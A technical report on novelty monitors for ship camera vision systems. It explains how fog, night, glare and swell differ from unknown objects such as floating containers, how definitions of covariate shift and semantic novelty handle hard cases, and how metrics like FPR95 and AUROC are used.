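# Telling Weather, Light and Sea State from Unknown Objects in Ship Cameras

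## Ship cameras and the monitors that watch for the unfamiliar

Ships and unmanned boats increasingly use cameras and software to detect other vessels, buoys and floating hazards. The software is trained on example images, but at sea the cameras also capture images unlike any of them. The weather, light or waves may be different, or there may be an object ahead of a kind that was not in the examples.

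When a ferry crosses ahead in fog, the camera may show only a pale grey block that fades into the sky. The software was trained on images of thousands of ferries, most of them taken on bright days, with a crisp waterline and rows of windows. The ferry itself is still a familiar object, so the software should either recognise it or report that the view is too poor to trust.

On a clear day with a calm sea, a shipping container may float almost level with the surface, with one corner showing. The image is as sharp as any in the training collection, and nearly all of it is ordinary water. But the collection had no containers, so the ship needs an alarm.

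The Canadian Coast Guard reported about 35 lost containers "floating and partially submerged" in *NAVWARN details* (2021), a warning to ships off the west coast of Vancouver Island. The World Shipping Council (2026), a trade body for container lines, estimates that ships lost 1,478 of the roughly 280 million containers they carried in 2025, or about five in a million, up from 576 lost the year before. Most people who assemble training images therefore probably have few photographs of a floating container.

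Engineers call the ferry's case covariate shift, meaning that the images look different but the kinds of object in them stay the same. The container's case is semantic novelty, meaning that the image contains a kind of object missing from the system's training data. Both images are out-of-distribution (OOD), which means only that they differ from the training data in some respect. A system therefore needs more than an OOD label to distinguish the two cases.

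### What a camera adds on the bridge

Rule 5 of the *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972* requires every vessel to keep a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate". On most merchant ships, the look-out relies on a person at the window, a radar, and a receiver for the automatic identification system (AIS), which vessels use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio. Radar has a long range and works in weather that people cannot see through. But it also picks up echoes from waves, and it may not detect small vessels, ice and other floating objects at an adequate range. Rule 6 requires navigators to allow for that possibility when choosing a safe speed. AIS shows only vessels that transmit, and some switch it off or send false data.

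Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compare the common shipboard sensors and rate the visible-light camera as fairly cheap, with medium range and high resolution. They list its uses as finding targets by day, monitoring channels at short range, helping ships berth, and checking a target's identity. Rain, snow, haze, low light and glare degrade its performance.

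When fog hides the ferry from the camera, the crew still has its AIS message and most of its radar echo. A container sends no AIS message, and because most of it is under water, its radar echo may be too weak to stand out from the waves. On a clear day, the camera and the person at the window may be the only means of noticing it.

That person may not always be there. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code applies from 1 July 2026 but is not yet binding, and a mandatory version should enter into force on 1 January 2032. The master stays responsible for the ship even when ashore, and then depends on what the ship's sensors and software send back.

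### Detectors and obstacle segmentation

Most camera software for ships uses one of two neural network designs. A neural network is a program whose internal settings are adjusted during training until its outputs match the labels people gave to example images.

A detector draws a box round each object it finds and labels the box with a name from a fixed list and a confidence value. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), a study of detectors faced with objects outside their list, the network typically proposes about a thousand boxes for an image, and the software discards every box whose confidence falls below a set level. Training rewards the network for locating listed objects and for ignoring everything else.

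The detector can then mishandle an unlisted object in two ways. It may give the object a listed name with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so that a container is reported as a boat, or no box may pass the threshold, so that the container is missing from the output. The second error is common. Montoya and colleagues examined a detector trained on street-driving images and found that it produced no box on 59% of the images in one set meant to contain only unlisted things. These were everyday photographs, not views of the sea, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

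Obstacle segmentation was developed because it is difficult to list every object a boat might meet. Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* that an obstacle could be driftwood, a diver, a pier or the shore itself. A segmentation network labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle without identifying the object. From these labels, the software in *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles* (2020) takes the largest connected patch of water as the surface on which the boat can travel, and reports each blob of non-water pixels inside that patch as a possible obstacle. In principle, this method can detect a container without recognizing it as one, as long as it looks different from water.

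The network has also learnt from examples what water looks like, and water's appearance changes with light and place. Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023) built *LaRS*, a collection of about 4,000 labelled images from lakes, rivers and seas, and tested the same segmentation network after training it on different image sets. They counted a floating or moving obstacle as found when the network marked more than 70% of its area. After training on *LaRS*, the network found 80% of the obstacles, and 68% of its reports were real. Training on an older set of 1,325 images, all taken at sea, mainly added false reports. The network still found 70% of the obstacles, but only 28% of its reports were real.

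They also tested networks that combine both designs, marking out each object and assigning it to one of eight classes, including an open "other" class. The best of these often labelled objects from the rarer classes as boats or ships, and often marked buoys, swimmers and animals as water. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) describes a later contest in which the three winning entries clearly beat the earlier results on the same benchmark. The organisers still listed two open problems: unfamiliar water reflections and tiny objects, which would include a half-sunk container seen from a distance.

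### Why there is always an answer

Larger image collections help, but ships can still meet objects that the collections don't include. *A comprehensive review of datasets and deep learning techniques for vision* (Trinh, Mercelis and Anwar, 2024) surveys 38 image collections for unmanned surface craft. The 17 listed for training detectors each cover between one and 14 kinds of object. A large collection may also have little variety, as with one Korean collection that has more than two million images but only five kinds of object.

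The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) contrasts traditional classifiers, which must put every input into one of their trained classes, with systems that can also reject an input as unknown. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier they built for an autonomous ferry in Denmark. Its seven classes are red buoy, green buoy, person or kayak, commercial vessel, leisure craft, sailboat with the sail up and sailboat with the sail down. Given a picture of a container, it returns one of those seven classes. Its accuracy of about 97% applies only to objects from the known classes. A segmentation network likewise gives every pixel one of its labels. A detector can report nothing, but the rest of the ship's system then cannot distinguish an overlooked container from empty sea.

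### The novelty monitor

The vision software does not signal when an input is unlike its training data, so engineers add a second program, called a novelty monitor. It compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm when the input looks unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such monitoring as one part of a larger job that also includes checking the sensors, the flow of data and the delay in the model's response.

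The monitor gives each input a novelty score, a number that should be higher the less familiar the input is. Some scores are based on the vision network's confidence, and others on how far the new image is from the training images in the network's internal representation. An operator or designer sets a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more unknown objects but disturbs the crew more often. This threshold is separate from the detector's confidence level, which determines whether a box appears.

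A monitor can score a whole image, a region or a single pixel. Many monitors for detectors score only the boxes that the detector draws, so if the detector misses the container, the monitor has nothing to score and raises no alarm. Montoya and colleagues found that the combination of detector and monitor correctly located and flagged about 14% of unlisted objects that resembled listed ones, such as a zebra for a detector trained on horses. For the least similar objects, the share fell to about 3% with most types of score and about 9% with the best. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would give the monitor more boxes to examine, but more of them would be doubtful.

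### How to measure a monitor

At a given threshold, a monitor has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of unknown objects that set off an alarm; the rest are missed novelties. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an unknown object that set off an alarm. An alarm for the ferry in fog is a false alarm, since a ferry is a known object in any weather.

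FPR95, short for false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, is a monitor's false-alarm rate when its novelty-score threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown objects. For example, if a test contains 20 image regions with unknown objects and 100 without, the threshold must be low enough for 19 of the 20 to score above it. If 30 of the other 100 regions also score above it, the FPR95 is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. A monitor that assigned scores at random would have an FPR95 of about 95%, because a threshold that caught nearly all the unknown objects would catch nearly everything else too.

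AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. Pairing each of the 20 unknown objects with each of the 100 other regions gives 2,000 pairs. If the unknown object has the higher score in 1,800 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. A perfect monitor reaches 1 and a random one 0.5.

Researchers disagree about which cases count as "positive", so FPR95 can mean two different things. *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for monitors on learning agents, counts the anomalies as positive, as in the example above. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) count the familiar inputs as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. In the example, if 8 of the 20 unknown objects scored below the level that passes 95 of the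 100 other regions, this version would be 40%, compared with 30% for the other. The survey describes its version as a measure of a model's "propensity for false alarms", but on a ship these errors are missed objects, such as containers.

Becktor and colleagues noticed that papers in the field switch between the two versions without explanation, even when citing one another, so they reported both. On their ship images, one monitor raised a false alarm on 44% of the known objects when it caught 95% of the unfamiliar images. When it instead accepted 95% of the known objects, it missed 32% of the unfamiliar images. The choice of version also changes how much progress a method appears to make. Between their plainest monitor and their best, the share of unfamiliar images missed fell by 24 percentage points, while the false-alarm rate fell by only 9. Their unfamiliar images came from public collections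 of textures, house numbers, rooms and landscapes, so these figures don't measure how the monitors would respond to a container.

From here on, unknown objects are the positive class, and FPR95 means the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of them. The reverse quantity is always written out in full as the share of unknown objects accepted. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

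A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. The monitor from Becktor and colleagues with the 44% false-alarm rate had an AUROC of 0.90. The two measures can also rank monitors differently. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the monitor with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-alarm rate for eight of nine kinds of disturbance, but for the ninth, the monitor with fewer false alarms had the lower AUROC. Montoya and colleagues stress that neither measure accounts for objects the detector never boxed, because those objects have no scores to compare.

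Both figures depend on which images testers count as ordinary. If all of these come from clear days, the test never includes the ferry in fog, and a monitor that sounds an alarm at every fog bank can still achieve an excellent FPR95. Full-spectrum detection is a stricter test that counts the foggy ferry as ordinary, so the monitor must accept it while still flagging the container.

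## Covariate shift and semantic novelty: definitions and hard cases

The ferry in fog and the floating container each differ from the training images in only one way. At sea, the light, water and objects usually change together, so researchers need a rule for what counts as the look of an image and what counts as the kind of thing in it. They have proposed several, which give different answers on cases that a ship will eventually meet.

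### Attributes that settle the category

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) distinguish two kinds of attributes of what an image shows. Semantic attributes determine its category. For a ferry, these might be a long hull, high sides, rows of windows and a vehicle ramp. Covariate attributes, such as the fog, the time of day, the distance and the colour of the water, can vary while the category stays the same.

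Formally, they treat both the attributes and the pixels of an image as determined by a hidden description of the scene. The training images have one distribution over the semantic attributes, p_train(S), and another over the covariate attributes, p_train(C), which give how often each possible value occurs. The images a system receives in use have their own distributions, p_test(S) and p_test(C). Semantic shift means that p_test(S) differs from p_train(S), and covariate shift means that p_test(C) differs from p_train(C). In their example, a vision system that learnt to recognise cars by day faces a semantic shift when it is shown a bicycle and a covariate shift when night falls.

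Semantic novelty and covariate shift are separate, so an image can show both. An unknown object such as a container shows only semantic novelty on a clear day, a known object such as a ferry shows only covariate shift in fog, and a container in fog shows both.

Taken literally, the semantic condition covers more than new kinds of object. A boat that moves from a fishing harbour to a ferry route will meet more ferries and fewer trawlers, which changes p(S) even though every vessel is of a familiar kind. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) treats changes in the proportions of known classes separately, as label shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), which presents a test set of everyday photographs, sets a stricter condition that the labels of the new images must not overlap with the training labels. This report uses "semantic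 novelty" in that stricter sense.

Wang and colleagues also give an older formulation, in terms of images and their correct labels. Covariate shift occurs when the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. Semantic shift occurs when the correct labels change but the images do not. This definition of semantic shift describes a change in naming rules, so it does not fit the container, because a photograph of a container is a new kind of image. The definition of covariate shift is common to several papers, and it fits the ferry as long as the image still shows enough to identify a ferry.

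Wang and colleagues grant that no way of framing these shifts is uniquely best. They describe the covariate axis as covering whatever the search for new classes leaves out. In their tests, this includes digitally added noise, artists' renderings of familiar things, and photographs of birds pasted onto unusual backgrounds. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, divide covariate shift into two kinds. They call a change of style, such as from photographs to sketches, a domain shift, and a change in lighting, camera or sensor quality an in-domain shift. The covariate shifts in ship-camera images will mostly be in-domain.

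### Broad shapes and fine detail

Viviers and colleagues then define both shifts by image frequencies, without referring to objects. They blur each image slightly with a filter that replaces every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The blurred copy, L, holds the low frequencies, which are the broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. Subtracting L from the original leaves H, the high frequencies, which are sharp edges, fine texture and sensor noise.

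Under this definition, semantic shift is a change in p(L), the distribution of L, while p(H | L), the distribution of the detail H that goes with a given L, stays roughly constant. Covariate shift is a change in p(H | L) while p(L) stays roughly constant.

The definition suits a faulty camera. If the sensor becomes noisier, the blurred copies look much the same as before, but the grain on top of them changes. An engineer can look for such a change without a list of objects or any labels, which was the purpose of the work.

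Weather fits the formal definition badly. Fog washes out detail, but it also changes the broad shades, for example by lightening the ferry's dark hull. Nightfall lowers overall brightness, which is the lowest frequency in the image. Both would lean towards semantic shift, or fall under neither heading. Viviers and colleagues want a detector to respond to covariate shifts in every frequency band, including contrast adjustments, which goes beyond their formal definition. A distant container causes the opposite error. If it is only two pixels wide, even a slight blur spreads it into the surrounding water, and much of what distinguishes it ends up in H with the noise.

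For a ship, the frequency definition describes sensor faults reasonably well but fog and containers poorly. The two-axis definition handles both, provided someone has decided what the categories are.

### The class list decides what is new

Whether an object is novel depends on the classes a system uses. The Danish ferry classifier covers only buoys, people and vessels. In *LaRS*, Žust and colleagues labelled each movable object as a boat, row boat, paddle board, buoy, swimmer, animal, float or "other", and labelled shores and piers separately as static obstacles. For the segmentation tests, they merged everything solid into a single obstacle class.

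| Object ahead | Danish ferry classifier | *LaRS*, full labels | *LaRS*, merged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting log | unknown | known (other) | known (obstacle) |
| Seal | unknown | known (animal) | known (obstacle) |
| Pier | unknown | known (static obstacle) | known (obstacle) |
| Swimmer | known (person or kayak) | known (swimmer) | known (obstacle) |

With the merged labels, no solid object can be semantically novel, because every one is an obstacle by definition. The network may still fail to recognise a log when one appears. The "other" class has the same problem, because a network learns it from whatever objects had that label in the training images. A shipping container belongs to the class by name, but if none of the examples resembled one, the class gives the network little help in recognising it. Žust and colleagues remark that even buoys, people and animals vary so much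 in appearance that finding them comes close to anomaly detection.

Broad classes also make it harder to separate covariate shift from semantic novelty. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, so it should be novel, but the classifier may in effect have learnt to tell animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is a familiar kind of thing with an unfamiliar look. They call this a semantically grounded covariate shift. A seal would pose the same problem for a marine system whose training images for "animal" all showed seabirds.

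The lists of known and novel classes can also overlap. Yang and colleagues found that one earlier test collection treated pastry dough as novel to a classifier that already had a class for dough. In another, the novel class "basin" contained many pictures indistinguishable from the known class "lakeside". To build their own collection, they removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of a training class, along with classes that people confuse by eye. The manual selection took about 20 hours and left 637 classes. Comparable cleaning is not possible on a ship under way, because the objects it encounters have no labels.

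"Known" and "unknown" have meaning only relative to a stated list of classes, and the training examples for each class matter as much as its name.

### Hard cases at sea

On calm water, a moored boat is reflected upside down beneath itself. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a study of drones that look for obstacles at sea, lists reflections alongside haze and low contrast at the horizon as changes in the look of the images. The two-axis definition agrees for the image as a whole, since the water surface can vary while the boat remains a boat. It works less well for a monitor that scores regions, because it assumes there is an object whose category could stay the same. The region under the boat shows a bow, a mast and a hull, which are the semantic attributes of a boat, but contains no object. A segmentation system avoids this difficulty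 because it can label the region as water, and the reflection is then water that looks unusual. Under the frequency definition, the reflection leans towards semantic shift because it adds a large dark shape to L, much as a second boat would.

A large patch of sun glitter is covariate shift under the two-axis definition because light and waves cause it. It fits neither condition of the frequency definition, because each requires either L or H to stay constant. Glitter changes both, since it brightens the whole patch and scatters sharp points across it.

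The two-axis definition also has trouble if a container is floating inside the patch. The scene contains an unknown object, so by this definition it is semantic novelty, but the glare may have turned every pixel there white. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a laboratory in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 pictures of them under different lighting and camera settings. Some of the pictures had lost the visual features that a classifier needs. A tester who included the container image in a benchmark would record a missed novelty that no monitor could have detected from that image alone.

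The ferry in fog becomes a hard case when the fog is thick enough to reduce it to a grey blob that could also be a tanker or an iceberg. Under the two-axis definition this is still covariate shift, because fog does not change what a ferry is. The older formulation requires the correct label for a given image to stay the same, but this image has no single correct label. Someone could identify the ferry from AIS data, but not from the image alone.

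Benchmarks tend to leave such cases out. The annotators of *LaRS* gave an "ignore" label to regions they could not outline reliably, and Yang and colleagues dropped classes that people cannot tell apart. Whether a person can recognise the subject of an image is also not a reliable sign of whether a network can. In Baek and colleagues' images, the camera settings that gave a network its best accuracy sometimes produced images so light that people struggled to see what was in them, while some settings that gave the worst accuracy left the subject easier for a person to recognise. The point at which the ferry becomes unrecognisable therefore depends on which person or network is classifying it.

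A capsized boat raises the question of whether pose is part of an object's kind. It is still a boat, so under the two-axis definition its orientation in the water is a covariate attribute and the upturned hull is not semantically novel. But most of the features people use to recognise a boat, such as the deck, cabin, mast and usual waterline, are no longer visible. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study cameras that find the runway for landing aircraft in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They define semantic shift differently, counting new attributes of known classes as well as new classes and unusual interactions between objects, so under their definition the hull is novel.

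Their wider definition is more useful to the ship here. A crew that receives the label "boat" expects a vessel that can steer and will follow the collision rules, but a capsized boat can do neither and may have people clinging to it. The definition is hard to limit, though. A yacht heeled far over by the wind and a tug with an unfamiliar crane on deck also have new attributes, and a monitor that treated all such cases as novel would raise many alarms for ordinary traffic.

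Sea ice can be a condition or an object, depending on the system's task. If the system classifies vessels, ice around a fishing boat is only background, like the unfamiliar scenery behind the birds in the tests by Wang and colleagues. If it separates water from obstacles, the ice itself needs a label. The right label depends on the ship, so no definition based on images alone can determine it. A thin sheet that would barely affect an icebreaker could hole a small plastic boat.

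The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which an automated function is designed to work, offers a way to avoid deciding whether ice counts as weather or as an object. The European aviation regulator's version, which Dario and colleagues cite, explicitly includes environmental and geographical limits. If the designers excluded icy waters, a ship that enters them has left its ODD and the crew should know. The approach helps only if something other than the camera, such as an ice chart or a water thermometer, can show that the ship has crossed the limit.

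A ship that reaches a new coast can encounter covariate shift and semantic novelty at the same time. For a system trained to label shores as static obstacles, cliffs in place of beaches are covariate shift. The floating rings of a fish farm may be semantic novelty, depending on whether the "float" or "other" class covers them, and a wind turbine might count as a static obstacle or fit no class. The two-axis definition allows for both changes at once, but evaluating a monitor requires knowing which one triggered the alarm. If every image from the new coast contains both cliffs and a fish farm, a monitor that reacts only to the cliffs would raise an alarm on every image and appear to have detected every farm.

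Wang and colleagues criticise standard benchmarks for taking their unknown objects from a different image collection, which changes the style of photograph along with the objects. Yang and colleagues add that monitors can exploit such hidden differences. For ships, the remedy would be to score regions separately and include images of the new coast with no farms or turbines in view.

### What a monitor should flag

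Even with agreed definitions, researchers disagree about which images deserve an alarm. One group would flag only new kinds of object, another any departure from the training data, and a third any input on which the vision system will be wrong. With the Danish ferry classifier, the three policies would give these results:

| What the camera sees | Flag new kinds | Flag any change | Flag any error |
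|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry in fog, classified correctly | silent | alarm | silent |
| Ferry in fog, classified as a leisure craft | silent | alarm | alarm |
| Ferry on an ordinary clear day, classified as a leisure craft | silent | silent | alarm |
| Floating container, whatever label it receives | alarm | alarm | alarm |

One argument for flagging only new kinds of object is that machine learning is meant to cope with examples that differ from those in training. A ferry in fog has a correct label, so the right remedy is a better classifier, but even a more robust classifier can't correctly label a container when the class list has no label for it. The images such a monitor flags are also worth keeping, because someone can label them and add the missing class. Since only the class list determines what counts as new, engineers can use the same test images for every model with that list. Full-spectrum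 detection flags only new kinds.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept that models should generalise to ordinary shifts, but deny that a classifier trained only on known classes can find new ones. A network trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If the features it uses for trucks also occur in the dog, it will confidently classify the dog as a truck. To demonstrate this, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs, scoring each image by its distance from the training images in the network's internal representation. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network represented dogs and cats almost identically. A better score would not have solved the problem in general. In a further experiment with larger networks, they trained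 a simple classifier directly on the internal representations of known and unknown images, which no real monitor could do in advance, and it still could not separate the harder sets cleanly.

This objection is strong against one way of detecting new kinds of object, but it does not undermine the aim, since Li and colleagues themselves say that a dog is plainly distinguishable from a truck. On a ship, the aim has a different weakness, shown in the second row of the table. When fog causes the classifier to misidentify a ferry, a monitor for new kinds of object correctly raises no alarm, so the crew gets no warning that the camera has become unreliable.

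Some would flag any change because these failures are silent. Viviers and colleagues point out that systems fail without any sign of trouble under in-domain shifts, and that in some specialised equipment such a shift can itself mean that the hardware is faulty. Nobody can list in advance all the conditions that will harm a network, so it seems prudent to report every departure from its training conditions. The monitor also needs no knowledge of the vision system. An engineer can build it from unlabelled images and keep it when the vision system changes.

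The best reason to distinguish changed conditions from unknown objects is that they call for different actions. Jaziri and colleagues note that one departure from the training data may call for cleaning up the image, another for discarding it, and a third for retraining the model, but a monitor that outputs a single number does not show which. Similarly, the officer on watch should slow down and rely more on radar in fog, but alter course for a floating container. Changed conditions are also so common at sea that an alarm for them would sound for much of an ordinary voyage, often while the vision system was working well.

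The third policy is based on whether the output is right, regardless of whether the input is unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor exists to discard wrong predictions and that testers should judge it by how well it does so. In their experiments, very good results at detecting unfamiliar data could give a false impression of safety. Familiarity is a loose guide to correctness because a network may read a shifted image correctly and, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out, classifiers usually get some of their own training images wrong.

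Baek and colleagues describe Averly and Chao's "model-specific" version of this policy. The monitor should accept every image of a known object that the model classifies correctly, whatever the conditions. It should reject known objects that the model misclassifies and all objects of new kinds, for which any answer is wrong. Baek and colleagues found that this policy suited their photographs better than the alternatives. Novelty scores for pictures taken under altered light and camera settings spanned the whole range from familiar to unfamiliar, so labelling them all familiar or all unfamiliar produced many errors.

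Wang and colleagues turned a similar idea into a measure, outlier-aware accuracy, which gives a system credit both for coping with a shift and for detecting when it cannot. Suppose a classifier correctly names the vessels in 70 of 100 photographs of known vessels in fog. If the monitor accepts 60 of those 70 and rejects 25 of the 30 that the classifier got wrong, the system has handled 85 of the 100 properly. The ten correct answers that the monitor rejected and the five wrong ones that it accepted count as errors. Wang and colleagues then average the result over many thresholds.

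This policy handles several of the hard cases. A reflection needs an alarm if the segmentation network marks it as an obstacle but not if it marks it as water, so nobody has to decide whether reflections count as semantic novelty. The ferry in thick fog remains difficult, because if the image supports no single label, there is no agreed way to tell whether the network's label is wrong.

Viviers and colleagues object that a model-specific standard gives every model its own criteria for rejecting data and assumes the model is already strong. Separate criteria are partly an advantage on a ship, because the monitor is there to protect one particular vision system. But each retraining changes which test images should raise an alarm, so engineers have to relabel the test set.

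A more serious objection is that the policy treats all errors alike. It counts calling a sailing boat a leisure craft and calling a container a leisure craft as one error each, so a monitor tuned to catch the most errors could raise most of its alarms over confusions between types of yacht. Žust and colleagues made a similar distinction between errors when they evaluated networks on *LaRS*. They regard misnaming an obstacle as less critical than failing to find it, so they also reported scores that ignore the class names.

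Dario and colleagues give each concern its own monitor rather than choosing a single policy. One checks whether conditions lie within the ODD, a second looks for inputs unlike the training data, and a third looks for signs that the model is about to fail. This arrangement would tell a crew that the ship had sailed into excluded waters, but it would not by itself distinguish the ferry from the container. If the ODD includes fog but the training images did not, both inputs are within the ODD and unlike the training data, so the second monitor would flag both.

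## What fog, rain, darkness, glare and swell do to the picture

Some changes at sea affect the whole frame. Fog fades everything beyond a certain distance, night darkens the view, and swell tilts it. These changes mostly make real obstacles harder to find. Other changes affect only one patch of water, such as a flash of sunlight, a streak of foam or the reflection of a moored boat. These mostly add false obstacles, because the patch can look like an object.

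Engineers model haze, low light, rain and snow with simple equations, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to make artificial bad-weather images for training networks. Most of these equations calculate g, the brightness the camera records for a pixel, from f, the brightness that pixel would have in a clear, well-lit view. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for the brightest value the camera can store.

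### Fog and haze

The haze equation comes from Koschmieder's law:

g = f × t + A × (1 − t)

A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera, from 1 in perfectly clear air down towards 0. As t falls, light scattered by the fog replaces light from the object, so a dark hull turns pale.

In evenly spread fog, t = exp(−βd), where d is the distance to the object and β measures how thick the fog is. We can calculate β from the reported visibility V alone. If V is the distance at which a dark object keeps only 2% of its contrast with the sky, then exp(−βV) = 0.02, so β = 3.912/V.

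When visibility is 2 km and the ferry is 1 km away, β is 1.956 per kilometre and t is exp(−1.956), or about 0.14. If the hull has a brightness of 0.2 in clear air and the sky behind it 0.8, the camera records the hull as 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.86, or about 0.72. The gap between hull and sky shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.08, so the ferry keeps about 14% of its contrast.

The same factor applies to any two shades at that distance, so the windows and the waterline fade along with the outline. At 500 metres the ferry would keep 38% of its contrast. These figures define visibility by 2% contrast. Weather services often use 5% instead, which makes β about 3.0/V and leaves the ferry with 22% of its contrast at 1 km.

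Fog changes the whole frame, but unevenly. Water near the bow looks almost normal, while the horizon may be invisible. A floating container that barely stands out from the water on a clear day could be invisible in fog at 1 km, which a ship at 15 knots covers in just over two minutes.

Fog can also hide land. Žust and colleagues show a seemingly simple scene from *LaRS* in which slight fog led several networks to label a large landmass entirely as water. This is only one example, but the error is dangerous because the ship's software would treat the land as open sea.

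### Darkness

The low-light equation is g = r × l, where r is the share of light that a surface reflects and l is the illumination, between 0 and 1. If l is 0.1, every difference in brightness shrinks to a tenth. An alternative version is g = f^γ + n, in which an exponent γ above 1 darkens the image and n is sensor noise. With γ = 3, two dark shades of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.008 and 0.001. The gap between them shrinks to less than a tenth but the noise is unchanged, so an unlit container on black water can easily disappear into the noise.

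Both versions darken a daytime scene. A real night also has navigation lights, shore lamps and their long reflections on the water, which are bright patches that daytime images don't contain. Artificially darkened training images therefore show only part of what a ship's camera records at night.

*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of an annual set of contests in ship and boat vision. In one contest, teams segmented scenes using an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a laser scanner together. The organisers scored movable obstacles by intersection over union, the area that both the network and the annotators marked as obstacle divided by the area that either marked. The winner scored 79% on daytime images and 35% on night images. The next two teams fell from 70% to 7% and from 61% to 14%.

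Darkness may not account for the whole drop, because the teams had access to the daytime labels while the night labels were hidden, and the two sets show different scenes. But most of the networks performed very poorly at night even though they had a thermal camera, which needs no daylight.

### Rain, snow and wet lenses

The rain equation, g = f + R, adds a layer of bright streaks, R, to the scene, f. Snow needs a different equation because a flake can block the view: g = f × (1 − S) + M × S. Here S is how completely a flake covers the pixel, and M is the colour of the snow. Where S is 1, the camera records only the flake. For mixed weather, Liu and colleagues first darken the scene, then add rain or snow, and finally add haze. Taken literally, this order adds as much haze to a raindrop one metre from the lens as to the ship behind it.

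Rain streaks and snowflakes cover the whole frame, but each one is a small bright mark about the size of a distant buoy in the image. The rain equation leaves out drops on the lens, which may matter more. A drop smears part of the scene into a blob that stays in the same place in the frame while the ship moves.

Networks can even mistake marks added to an image for obstacles. *2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2023) reports that one team in an earlier MaCVi contest noticed its network labelling the time printed on some test images as an obstacle.

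### Swell

Swell moves the camera, so every object shifts and tilts in the frame. Prasad, Prasath and colleagues measured the horizon by hand in 11 videos taken from a moving vessel for *Challenges in video based object detection in maritime scenario using computer vision* (2016). Within a video, the horizon rose up to 436 pixels above its average position and dropped up to 468 below it. Its tilt differed from the average by up to 26 degrees. In their videos from a fixed camera on shore, the horizon never moved more than 14 pixels or tilted by more than one degree.

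This motion adds no false shapes, but it can move familiar objects to unusual places in the frame. In *LaRS*, vessels mostly appear near the middle of the frame, at the usual height of the horizon. A network that relied on that pattern would do worse when the bow dropped. Swell also hides low objects. A container may be visible from the top of one wave and hidden behind the next, so it appears in only some frames.

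Prasad and colleagues also tested two older methods that find the horizon by looking for a long straight line between two regions of different colour. For both, the median error in height was about 118 pixels on the videos from the vessel but under 2 pixels on videos from a floating buoy. The buoy's camera also moved a great deal, so motion was not the main problem. Ships and vegetation added lines that could be confused with the horizon, and in haze the colours of sea and sky could be almost impossible to tell apart.

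Segmentation networks have since made this step less important, because they do not need to find the horizon first. But the winners of a 2026 MaCVi contest on matching buoys to a chart still began by estimating the horizon to correct for the vessel's roll.

### Shapes on the water

Sun glitter, whitecaps, wakes and reflections each change only part of the picture. A wave face produces a flash only while it is tilted at the right angle to the sun and the camera, so the flashes keep moving. Nothing can be recovered from the pixels where a flash is too bright for the camera, whereas fog leaves a fainter image of the scene.

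Foam and wakes are lasting shapes with definite edges. An older approach, which learnt a video's background and reported whatever differed from it, failed on them. Prasad and colleagues ran 34 such programs from a 2014 competition on videos of ships. In the examples they show, the programs either reported patches of water as objects or missed real objects while suppressing the water. These programs are designed for backgrounds that stay still or move only within a small area, as leaves do. They treat organised motion as a sign of an object, but waves also move in an organised way.

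Reflections are the most convincing false objects because they have the outline and colours of a real boat. They are strongest on calm water, so they are more common on rivers and canals and in harbours than on the open sea. A ship's camera may record few of them for days and then many as the ship enters port.

New coastlines also change the view, because both the shore and the water beside it may be unlike anything in the training images. Žust and colleagues trained the segmentation network K-Net on different image sets. When all the training images came from the sea, only 28% of the obstacles it reported on *LaRS* were real. Adding just 153 images from inland waters with strong reflections raised that share to 52%, while the share of obstacles found fell by only three points.

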